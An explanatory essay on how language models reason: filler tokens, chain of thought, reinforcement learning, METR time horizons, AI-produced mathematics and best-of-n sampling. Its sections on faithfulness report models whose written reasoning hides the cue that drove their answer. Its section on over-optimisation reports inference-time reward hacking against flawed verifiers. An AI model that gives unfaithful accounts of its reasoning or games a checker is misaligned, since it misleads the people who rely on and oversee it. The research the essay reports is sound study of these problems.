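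Filler helps because the network processes every token, including meaningless ones. At each filler position, it can use information from the problem, compute something and store the result where later positions can read it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports this in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was a chain of equations, like "if *x* = 51 and *y* = 2*x* − 21, what is 3*y* − 79?" Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on it from 31% to 61%. Brauer and colleagues could read intermediate values, such as *y* = 81 above, from the network's internal state at the positions of the filler dots.

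They also tested whether the model used those values. They replaced the results stored at the dots in one question with those from another question that differed only in the value of *y*. The answer changed in about 35% of cases, and in 6% it became the answer to the other question. Most of the changes only made the answer wrong, so the experiment shows that the model relies on what it stores at the dots, but not that it relies on that alone.

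This hidden work differs from written reasoning. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each value appeared in the network just before the model wrote it down. With dots, the values appeared through the layers in the same order as when the model answered without filler, but were spread over more positions. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes the gain from filler as extra parallel width, which leaves the network's depth unchanged. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a fixed-depth transformer with filler can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, so no number of dots would let it track the five cups indefinitely.

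Filler can also lower accuracy. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tried 17 kinds on a Qwen model that was multiplying four-digit numbers. After ten worked examples, the model was right about 91% of the time. Fibonacci numbers added 1.5 points, while the names of animals or fruits cut its accuracy to almost zero, presumably because they led it to do something other than multiply. So a change in score doesn't always measure extra computation. Greenblatt's result is more convincing because three very different kinds of filler gave nearly the same gain.

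### A story takes thousands of passes

These limits on a single pass apply much less directly to a story than to a one-word answer. Even with no reasoning beforehand, a model runs one pass for every token of the story, usually thousands in total. Each pass can use the text so far and the intermediate results the network stored while processing it. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their proof doesn't cover a model that reads back its own output. By writing a token and reading it again, the model can carry a result from its last layer back to its first, and so continue a chain of steps that needs more layers than one pass provides.

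How much this helps depends on what the story puts into words. If the narrator describes the cups after every swap, each sentence records where the coins are, so the model only has to work out one swap at a time. If the narrator skips to the end and says the gold coin is under the third cup, the model has to work out all the swaps before it writes "third".

The same is true when a model writes a detective. If the detective reasons aloud for a page before naming the murderer, the model has hundreds of passes in which to work out who did it. But when the detective names the murderer on entering the room, the model can use only what it has worked out from the story so far, and any explanation that follows has to fit that name. So the instant insights that make a character look most brilliant are the hardest for a model to get right when it writes straight through.

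A model could make up for this by preparing the name earlier, while writing about something else. Researchers have looked for such preparation in rhyming couplets, where a good second line has to lead up to its last word. *What's the plan?* (2026) found evidence of it in 23 open models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) predicted the rhyme from the network's internal state at the line break and found that the ability to prepare emerged in larger models.

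But even if a likely rhyme can be read from the network, the model may not be using it to write the line. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested this in smaller open models by altering their internal state. Changes at the line break didn't affect which rhyme the model chose, but the same changes just before the rhyming word did. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) likewise found that models started the second line with little planning and looked back for the rhyme only near its end. An earlier study of a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did find words planned in advance, though only in about half of its poems. Planning probably becomes more common as models grow, but a murder mystery can require it over hundreds of pages rather than the few words of a couplet.

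## What does reasoning in writing before the answer add?

A model that writes a mystery straight through has only the story so far to help it name the murderer. The simplest remedy is to let it first go through the suspects, test their alibis and settle on a culprit in text that the reader never sees. It can then write a detective who knows the answer on entering the room. Dan Wells did much the same when he spent a few days on an idea that his hacker character has in seconds. A model's preliminary text is called a chain of thought, and its length determines how many steps the model can take in sequence.

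### Following ten pointers

Twelve boxes each hold a slip of paper with the number of another box.

| Box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 7 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 3 |

Start at box 4, go to the box named on its slip, and keep going until you have moved ten times. Where are you?

A model that has to answer immediately must get through all ten moves in one forward pass. It can't look up box 9 until it has found that box 4 leads there, so each lookup needs a later layer than the one before. The network could shorten this by working out where two moves lead from every box, combining those results to get four moves, and combining again to get eight. From box 4, two moves lead to box 1, four to box 12 and eight to box 2. The last two moves lead from box 2 to box 8. This takes four rounds of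 combining instead of ten lookups in a row, but the network has to do it for many boxes in parallel, and it has to have learned the method in training.

A model that can write needs no shortcut. It writes

4 → 9 → 1 → 7 → 12 → 3 → 10 → 5 → 2 → 11 → 8

and for each new number it only has to find the previous one in the table and copy the slip. Each number it writes becomes input to the next pass, so the text serves as working memory. A chain of a thousand moves would take a thousand lookups, each about as easy as the first.

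The number of operations a model can do in a row therefore grows with the length of the text it writes. The 60-layer transformer in the earlier calculation can do 5,160 in one pass, and about five million if it writes 1,000 tokens first. But each token carries little information, at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, so a model has to spell out any result that it feeds back to its first layer.

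The best current models need less written reasoning for this puzzle than the explanation suggests. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups with perfect accuracy and no written reasoning. The result doesn't show whether it used a shortcut. If complexity theorists are right about TC⁰, any network of fixed depth will fail once the chains are long enough, while a model that writes its steps can write more of them for a longer chain.

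### What the theorems prove

Merrill and Sabharwal, who proved the limit on a single pass, found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that the gain from written steps depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the length of the input, *n*.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most what a computer can do with memory of about log *n* bits |
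| About *n* | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, such as tracking the five cups, and possibly more |
| A polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

For an input of a million tokens, a logarithmic number of steps is about twenty, and complexity theorists don't expect that to be enough to decide whether one-way streets connect two points on a map. Polynomially many steps help much more, because P contains most of the problems that people consider practical to compute. The result for P assumes that each position in the network can read only from earlier positions, not from itself, and that each layer rescales its input in a slightly unusual way.

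*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) proves that a transformer of constant depth can simulate any circuit with *T* gates by writing *T* tokens, provided *T* is polynomial in the input length *n*. The transformer can compute one gate per token, using the values it has already written. It needs only constant precision, and the amount of information it holds at each position grows only with log *n*. But the theorem allows a different circuit, and so a different network, for every input length, whereas a real model has to handle every length with the same network.

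Li and colleagues tested transformers on combining shuffles of five objects, as in the cup problem. Without written steps, the models mostly scored about 20%, no better than picking one of the five at random.

If the number of steps has no limit, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), proofs of this usually have the tokens record the machine's internal state and the contents of its memory tape. The transformer carries out the machine's steps by reading and extending that record.

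These theorems prove that suitable networks exist, not that training will find them. They also allow very long chains. A method that takes *n*³ steps on an input of *n* tokens needs a billion written tokens when the input is 1,000 tokens long. Some problems are outside P, so no polynomial amount of reasoning would be enough to solve them. For example, perfect play in chess, generalised to larger and larger boards, provably takes exponential time.

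A model can also add steps by looping through its layers, as Nanbeige does, without producing any words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looping can carry out every deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. When both are limited to a logarithmic number of rounds, looping can do strictly more. That makes sense, because each loop updates every position at once, while a written step adds a single token.

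### From a prompt to a training method

Chain of thought started as a way of writing prompts. Merrill and Sabharwal credit it to Nye and colleagues in 2021 and to Wei and colleagues in 2022. Wei's team put eight worked solutions in the prompt so that the model would show its own working in the same format. On a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from about 18% to 57%, with no further training.

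People who write out a solution usually leave out the false starts and the moment they noticed a mistake, though these are often the most useful parts of solving a hard problem. A model that imitates worked solutions learns to leave them out too.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own attempts, so the model doesn't need examples of reasoning to imitate. Suppose a model writes 16 chains of thought for a problem with a known answer, and a program checks only the final answers, scoring each 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If four are right, the average score is 0.25. In a common scheme, training then makes every token in the four successful chains more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and every token in the twelve failures less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If checking an intermediate result leads to more right answers, the model will check more often.

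OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on September 12, 2024, in a post called *Learning to Reason with LLMs*. Users of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, discussed it in the chat thread *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (2024). Jason Rute wrote there that the approach looked very similar to what already worked for formal theorem proving, where a model searches for proofs and improves by learning from its successes.

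In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained a model called R1-Zero without any worked examples, rewarding only correct answers and a required format. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from about 16% to more than 70%, while its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

Later that year, an experimental OpenAI model attempted the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad in two 4.5-hour sessions, the same as the human contestants. It had no tools or internet access. According to Scientific American, it solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, just enough for a gold medal, and only 26 of the 630 contestants did better. A Google DeepMind system got the same score. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*,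 the OpenAI team credits general methods, mainly reinforcement learning and more inference-time computation, more than anything built specially for mathematics.

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can mark the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of a task where it is harder to apply. Nobody can tell within seconds whether such a choice, or a plot twist, is good. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably.

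### Tasks that take people a week

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measurements of what models can do when they reason and use tools. It hires experienced programmers and security specialists to do a set of tasks, times them, and gives the same tasks to agents, which are models connected to software that lets them run code and work through many steps. An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes the human experts, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for two hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of around that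 length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and got mixed results on the rest.

The horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes in 2025. By March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, although the interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks.

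METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026, adding longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the main results: models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

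Without reasoning, Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. If a working week is 40 hours, its horizon with reasoning and tools is 60 to 160 times as long. That ratio reflects more than the gain from reasoning, partly because the tasks differ. METR's are mostly software, machine learning and security work, while the unaided tests include sudokus and crosswords. METR's agents can also run a program, read the error message and fix the bug, and human programmers would get much less done if they couldn't do that. METR's original paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. Ward and colleagues made a more direct comparison of horizons with and without reasoning, and found that those with reasoning grew about twice as fast.

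The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same holds for the unaided tests, Astra's jump from GPT-5.5's three minutes was smaller than it looks, and most of the remaining distance to a week is in the range where difficulty rises with length.

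The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the human testers needed, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a consistent error as large as the differences between testers.

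### Hundreds of theorems, mostly from single prompts

Mathematics shows more concretely what long reasoning can produce. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. In November, Quanta Magazine gave a count of 377 results (cited in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). OpenAI said that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent (reported in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

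According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. Even 1 million tokens is as much text as several long novels. These figures are totals, so the computation could have gone into one very long chain of thought or several shorter ones run in parallel.

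Leech and colleagues also report that OpenAI classed 63% of the problems as fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so most proved something general. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By the time of the article, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

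However, three hours of reasoning usually wasn't enough to solve a problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems. It made progress on about one in eleven and fully solved about one in seventeen, which is still a very high success rate for open research problems.

Some of the biggest results took more than one prompt and a few hours of work. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously been able to exclude zeros only from a thin, narrowing part of the region where they might lie. OpenAI notes that this proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computation. In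 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude, after what Torres describes as months of repeated, expert-guided work.

Earlier efforts had also needed more human help. In February 2026, OpenAI tried First Proof, a set of ten research problems. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* describes how staff sometimes suggested that a model try again and chose among its attempts. At least five of the ten proofs looked likely to be correct. By October, one prompt usually replaced this back-and-forth, and the model had to decide when to abandon an approach.

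### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Everything a model writes, including its mistakes, becomes input to later passes. If each lookup in the box puzzle is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten moves in a ten-move puzzle are right about 90% of the time. For a hundred moves the figure is about 37%, and for a thousand it is almost zero. A model can do much better if it checks its work, which helps explain why METR's paper emphasises recovery from mistakes.

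Comparing long and short chains of thought doesn't show whether the extra length helped, because models write more when a question is harder. Chess players likewise think longest about the positions they are most likely to get wrong. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues avoided this problem by varying how much reasoning they asked for on the same questions. They also built questions designed to mislead the model. In one kind, they told the model it had an apple and an orange, added some irrelevant probabilities about them, and asked how many fruits it had.

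Longer reasoning made Claude models more likely to use irrelevant numbers in a question. OpenAI's reasoning models were better at ignoring them, but tended to apply the solution to a famous puzzle whenever a question resembled one. On a task about predicting students' grades, some models first guessed sensibly that study time matters most, then shifted to less useful clues as they reasoned. The study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the models are now old and the questions were designed to mislead. It does show that more reasoning can make answers worse.

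The filler that helped Astra with competition mathematics lowered its accuracy on 106 numerical questions about strategic scheming. Ten filler numbers lowered it by about 14 percentage points, while 500 lowered it by only about four, which could be chance. So the harm didn't grow with the amount of filler. The numbers may simply have led Astra to wrong answers, as animal names did with Qwen.

A model that reasons for longer still has to recognise which of its ideas are good, and reasoning models still fall short on tasks that call for judgment. As part of METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Newsroom America reports that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

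A long argument can also mislead the people who read it. OpenAI first thought its proof for the second First Proof problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after seeing the official commentary and other people's analysis.

### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A model could settle on an answer first and then write a chain of thought that reads like an account of how it got there. Whether this is possible depends on the question. In the shuffling experiment by Li and colleagues, models without written steps could only guess, so a model that gets such a question right by writing out each shuffle must be using what it wrote. But Astra can follow ten pointers without writing them out, so when it does write them out, a correct answer doesn't show that it needed to.

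Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by altering the text. For *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short, reworded them or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the model's answer changed. They report that the model relied heavily on its reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Larger models tended to rely on it less, probably because they could more often answer without it.

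They also replaced the reasoning with dots, which didn't help their model. But Astra's gain from filler shows that some of what a recent model gets from a chain of thought may come from the extra passes rather than the words. That part seems limited, since the gain in competition mathematics stopped growing at around 500 numbers and filler adds no depth. Brauer and colleagues also saw each value appear inside DeepSeek V3 just before the model wrote it down, which suggests that the model was computing as it went.

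Even reasoning that influences the answer can leave out what mattered most. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong. In their chains of thought, they almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for choosing A. This and similar tricks lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. Both models came before reasoning models, so the 36-point figure is weak evidence about current ones. But training a model only on whether its final answer is right still doesn't directly reward accurate explanations.

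Outsiders can seldom check this for the most impressive results. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the October problems, and Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces". A finished proof doesn't record how the model found it either, and even two versions of a proof can differ. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on another OpenAI result, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof published with it, so studying the written proof won't show why the computer accepted the Lean one.

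## What does making many attempts and keeping the best add?

A writer who lists eight solutions to a character's problem can use the best one. A program can do the same with a language model by asking it the same question many times, since sampling picks tokens at random and the answers differ. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model makes *n* independent attempts, a judge scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. The judge may be a person, a test or another model.

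Making many attempts and keeping the best only works if at least one attempt is good and the judge can tell which. Monkeys hitting typewriter keys for long enough would produce *Hamlet*, but only someone who could recognise it could pick it out from the other pages.

### Coverage

Coverage is the probability that at least one of *n* attempts is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. If each attempt is correct with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. Independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

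coverage = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 0.02, ten attempts give coverage of about 18% and a hundred give 87%. An even chance of at least one success takes 35 attempts, and a 99% chance takes 228. Success rates this low are common in tasks with many steps. If an answer needs ten steps and each goes right 68% of the time, only about 2% of attempts get all ten right, which is why checking partial answers can save so much work.

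The formula applies to a single problem, and using the average *p* for a whole set of problems overestimates coverage. Suppose the model solves half the problems with probability 3.9% per attempt and the other half with probability 0.1%, for an average of 2%. A hundred attempts then cover 98% of the easier problems but only 10% of the harder ones. Overall coverage is 54%, compared with the 87% the formula gives for the average, because many attempts go to easier problems that the model has already solved.

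Assuming that every problem is equally hard can lead to a huge overestimate of what repeated attempts add. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a small model, Gemma-2B, attempt a set of competitive programming problems 10,000 times each. It solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had been equally hard, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86%.

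Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how the hardest problems slow average improvement. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts. But the average of these chances over all problems can shrink much more slowly if enough problems have a *p* close to zero. For example, if the values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after *n* attempts is 1/(*n* + 1), so ten attempts leave 9% of the problems unsolved. Putting the average *p* of 50% into the formula would give 0.1%.

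This also reduces the computation needed to forecast what more attempts will achieve. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate how *p* varies across the problems and calculate coverage from that. In tests on simulated data, this took 100 to 10,000 times less computation than extending the average curve. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, models the effect of training in a simplified setting. More training data reduces the number of very hard problems there, so each further attempt gains more, until only the problems' inherent difficulty remains. Levi therefore recommends prioritizing training until that point is near, then extra attempts.

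### From 16% to 56% with 250 attempts

Coverage is most useful when a program can check the answers. Brown and colleagues tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems reported to open-source software projects, where each project's own tests show whether a fix works. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the problems in one attempt and 56% when given 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also fixed more problems than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price. All these models are now obsolete, but the study shows how much repeated attempts can improve a weak model's results.

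The results were much worse when nothing could check the answers. On a sample of harder mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt was correct, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tested methods of choosing a final answer from those attempts, and the largest gain over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly.

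Some of that coverage could have come from lucky guesses, since only the final number was graded. To check, Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had led to correct answers on an easier set of problems. More than 90% of the chains were sound, so the reasoning would usually have given a good enough judge evidence that the answer was correct.

### Majority voting

The simplest way to choose an answer is majority voting, which needs no judge. The program returns the most common final answer. This works because mistakes vary more than correct answers do, which is also why a low temperature helped a model trained on chess games outplay the players it learned from.

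Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and never gives any particular wrong answer more than 10% of the time. A single attempt is usually wrong, but a vote among a hundred attempts is almost always right. If the model instead gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, a large enough vote is almost never right, so voting does worse than a single attempt.

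With enough attempts, voting solves exactly the problems where the model's most common answer is right. This explains why the gains in Brown and colleagues' experiment levelled off at around 100 attempts. By then the most common answer was mostly settled, and rare correct answers later couldn't change it. Voting also can't choose between stories, because no two drafts are the same.

### The best of a thousand drafts

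A proof is right or wrong, but a plot twist can be anything from dreadful to brilliant. For work like this, it makes more sense to ask how good the best draft is likely to be. Suppose the quality of a writer's drafts follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. All *n* drafts fall below a level *x* with probability Φ(*x*)ⁿ, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that one draft does and *x* is in standard deviations above the mean. Averaging over where the best draft falls gives

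*m*ₙ = ∫ *x* · *n* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*,

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The best of 10 drafts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in work therefore adds less than the one before.

These figures assume that the writer can tell which draft is best. Suppose instead that a judge picks the draft with the highest score, and that the judge's scores and true quality are jointly normal with correlation *r*. A draft that scores *z* standard deviations above average is then, on average, *rz* standard deviations above average in true quality. The rest of its true quality is independent of the score, so it averages zero even for the winner. Since the winner's score averages *m*ₙ, its true quality averages *r* × *m*ₙ, which is a fraction *r* of the possible gain.

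In the table below, an average draft is worth 50 points and the standard deviation is 10.

| Drafts | Perfect judge | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 65 | 62 | 58 |
| 100 | 75 | 70 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 76 | 66 |

A judge with *r* = 0.5 gains less from choosing among a hundred drafts than a perfect judge gains from choosing among ten, and would need nearly 600 to gain as much. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.8 helps about as much as writing ten times as many drafts. An author who has listed eight ideas may therefore gain more from showing them to a good editor than from thinking of another twenty. Even with a perfect judge, returns soon diminish, and a 90-point draft would take nearly 20,000 attempts.

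Learned verifiers, which are models that estimate the quality of an answer, vary a lot in accuracy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 of them in *RewardBench 2*. In most of the test, the verifier had to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best verifier averaged 84.1% across six kinds of task, but scored only 66.3% on judging whether an answer had followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter *u*. Verifiers that scored higher also tended to do better in best-of-n sampling.

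### How far selection can move a model

Best-of-n can only return something the model wrote. It can make any particular answer at most *n* times as likely as in a single attempt, because the answer has only *n* chances to appear. If a model produces a brilliant idea once in a million attempts, best-of-100 will return it at most once in 10,000 runs, so in practice selection can't find ideas that rare.

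Researchers also measure the average change across all the answers that best-of-n returns. For each answer, they take the probability that best-of-n returns it, divide by the probability that a single attempt produces it, and take the logarithm. The average of these logarithms is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Many papers gave its value for best-of-n as

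log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The formula log n − (n − 1)/n is often used for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original model, which measures how much keeping the best of n attempts changes the distribution of answers. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives only an upper bound. With natural logarithms, the bound is 1.4 for ten attempts, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand. A divergence of 3.6 would mean that the answers best-of-100 returns are typically about 37 times as likely as they were under the original model.

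The true divergence can be much smaller than this bound. If a model answers only "heads" or "tails", with equal probability, and the judge prefers heads, then best-of-*n* returns heads almost every time once *n* is large. But the probability of heads has at most doubled, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large *n* gets. The bound is nearly exact when a model is unlikely to write the same answer twice, as with stories.

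Beirami and colleagues also proved that the chosen answer beats a fresh attempt on the judge's scores at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, counting ties as half a win. This is because the fresh attempt is as likely as any of the *n* original attempts to be the best of all *n* + 1. Best-of-10 therefore wins at most 91% of the time.

### Wrong answers that pass

A program can keep sampling until a verifier accepts an answer, instead of comparing a fixed number of attempts. Even with unlimited attempts, this doesn't guarantee a correct answer if the verifier sometimes accepts wrong ones.

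Suppose 1% of attempts are correct, and a verifier accepts all of those along with 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the accepted answers are right. Making more attempts doesn't raise that percentage, because every new attempt has the same chances. For 90% of the accepted answers to be right, the verifier could accept only about one in 900 wrong answers.

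An exact verifier avoids this problem. The proof checker for Lean accepts only valid proofs, so extra coverage in formal mathematics means more proven theorems, provided the formal statements match what the mathematician meant. Tests for ordinary software are much less thorough. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran a much larger set of hidden tests on programs that had passed the standard tests for a set of coding tasks. One program, which was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, also turned decimals into whole numbers. The standard tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

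Weaker models wrote more of these false solutions. For some of them, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt. Such a model couldn't match that rate even with unlimited resampling.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when a wrong answer does damage. If a faulty program did four times as much harm as a working one did good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even ignoring the expense of the attempts. This is because models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so the later ones mostly go to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. The damage grew quickly for some models and slowly for others, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

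### When more attempts make the result worse

In the calculation with normally distributed drafts, more attempts help whenever *r* is above zero. Real judges can do worse than this calculation predicts, because their mistakes are often concentrated among the answers they score highest. Over-optimisation begins when selecting more strongly on an imperfect verifier's score makes the true result worse.

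*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a judge that scores most answers perfectly but reverses the order of the top few percent. If that group is the top 5%, the coverage formula gives a 40% chance that at least one of ten attempts falls in it, and a 92% chance for fifty. Best-of-n picks from that group whenever an attempt falls in it, so with many attempts it almost always chooses an answer the judge has misranked, even though the judge is right about 95% of all answers.

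Khalaf and colleagues compare choosing the highest-scoring of many answers to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The highest-scoring answer is usually good when there are few attempts, but as the number grows, it is increasingly likely to be one the judge overrates.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small Llama model make up to 512 attempts per question and used a learned verifier to pick the best. As the number of attempts grew, accuracy on grade-school word problems peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5%. On a set of harder and more varied reasoning tasks, it peaked at 17.3% and fell to 1.7%. Learned verifiers tend to reward features, such as formatting, that often go with good answers but don't make them correct. More attempts make it more likely that a wrong answer will have these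 features.

A mathematical bound shows why accuracy can rise and then fall. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n falls short of a good reference model by at most about

*C*/*n* + ε√*n*.

Here *C* is larger when the model writes answers like the reference model's less often, and ε is the judge's typical error on the model's ordinary answers. The first term shrinks with more attempts because a good answer is more likely to turn up. The second term grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to *n* times as likely, even one that the judge badly overrates. The judge's average squared error can therefore grow by a factor of *n*, and its typical error by √*n*.

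With *C* = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1.0 for ten attempts, 0.19 for 160, and 1.0 again for 10,000. A rising upper bound doesn't prove that the result gets worse, but Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the shortfall itself grows with √*n*.

A flawed judge doesn't always cause a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so it does no harm. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as *n* grows. It can keep improving, keep declining, improve and then decline, or decline and then recover.

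Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar split in a model simple enough to solve with equations. When the judge's preferences were close to the truth, more attempts steadily reduced the error. When they were far off, the error could grow once the number of attempts passed an optimum. They also observed such an optimum in tests on word problems with real language models as judges.

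### Ways to limit the damage

The most direct remedy is to stop at the peak. Because the curve turns at most once, Khalaf and colleagues could write a program that finds the best number of attempts from a sample of answers with both judge scores and true scores. Somebody has to supply the true scores, perhaps using a better but more expensive judge. They also tested a softer rule that usually picks a high-scoring answer, but not always the highest. When the judge was wrong only about the top 5%, a well-tuned version of this rule improved true quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more attempts.

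Huang and colleagues instead designed a method that limits how strongly a high score can favour an unusual answer. Its guaranteed minimum performance doesn't fall as the model makes more attempts. Ordinary best-of-n may still be the better choice when someone can tune *n*. Sriraman and Block (2026) proved in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that it is then essentially optimal if the aim is to win comparisons against another answer and the judge is usually right about which of two ordinary answers is better. Too many attempts still make results worse in their analysis, so they also offer a variant that prevents this.

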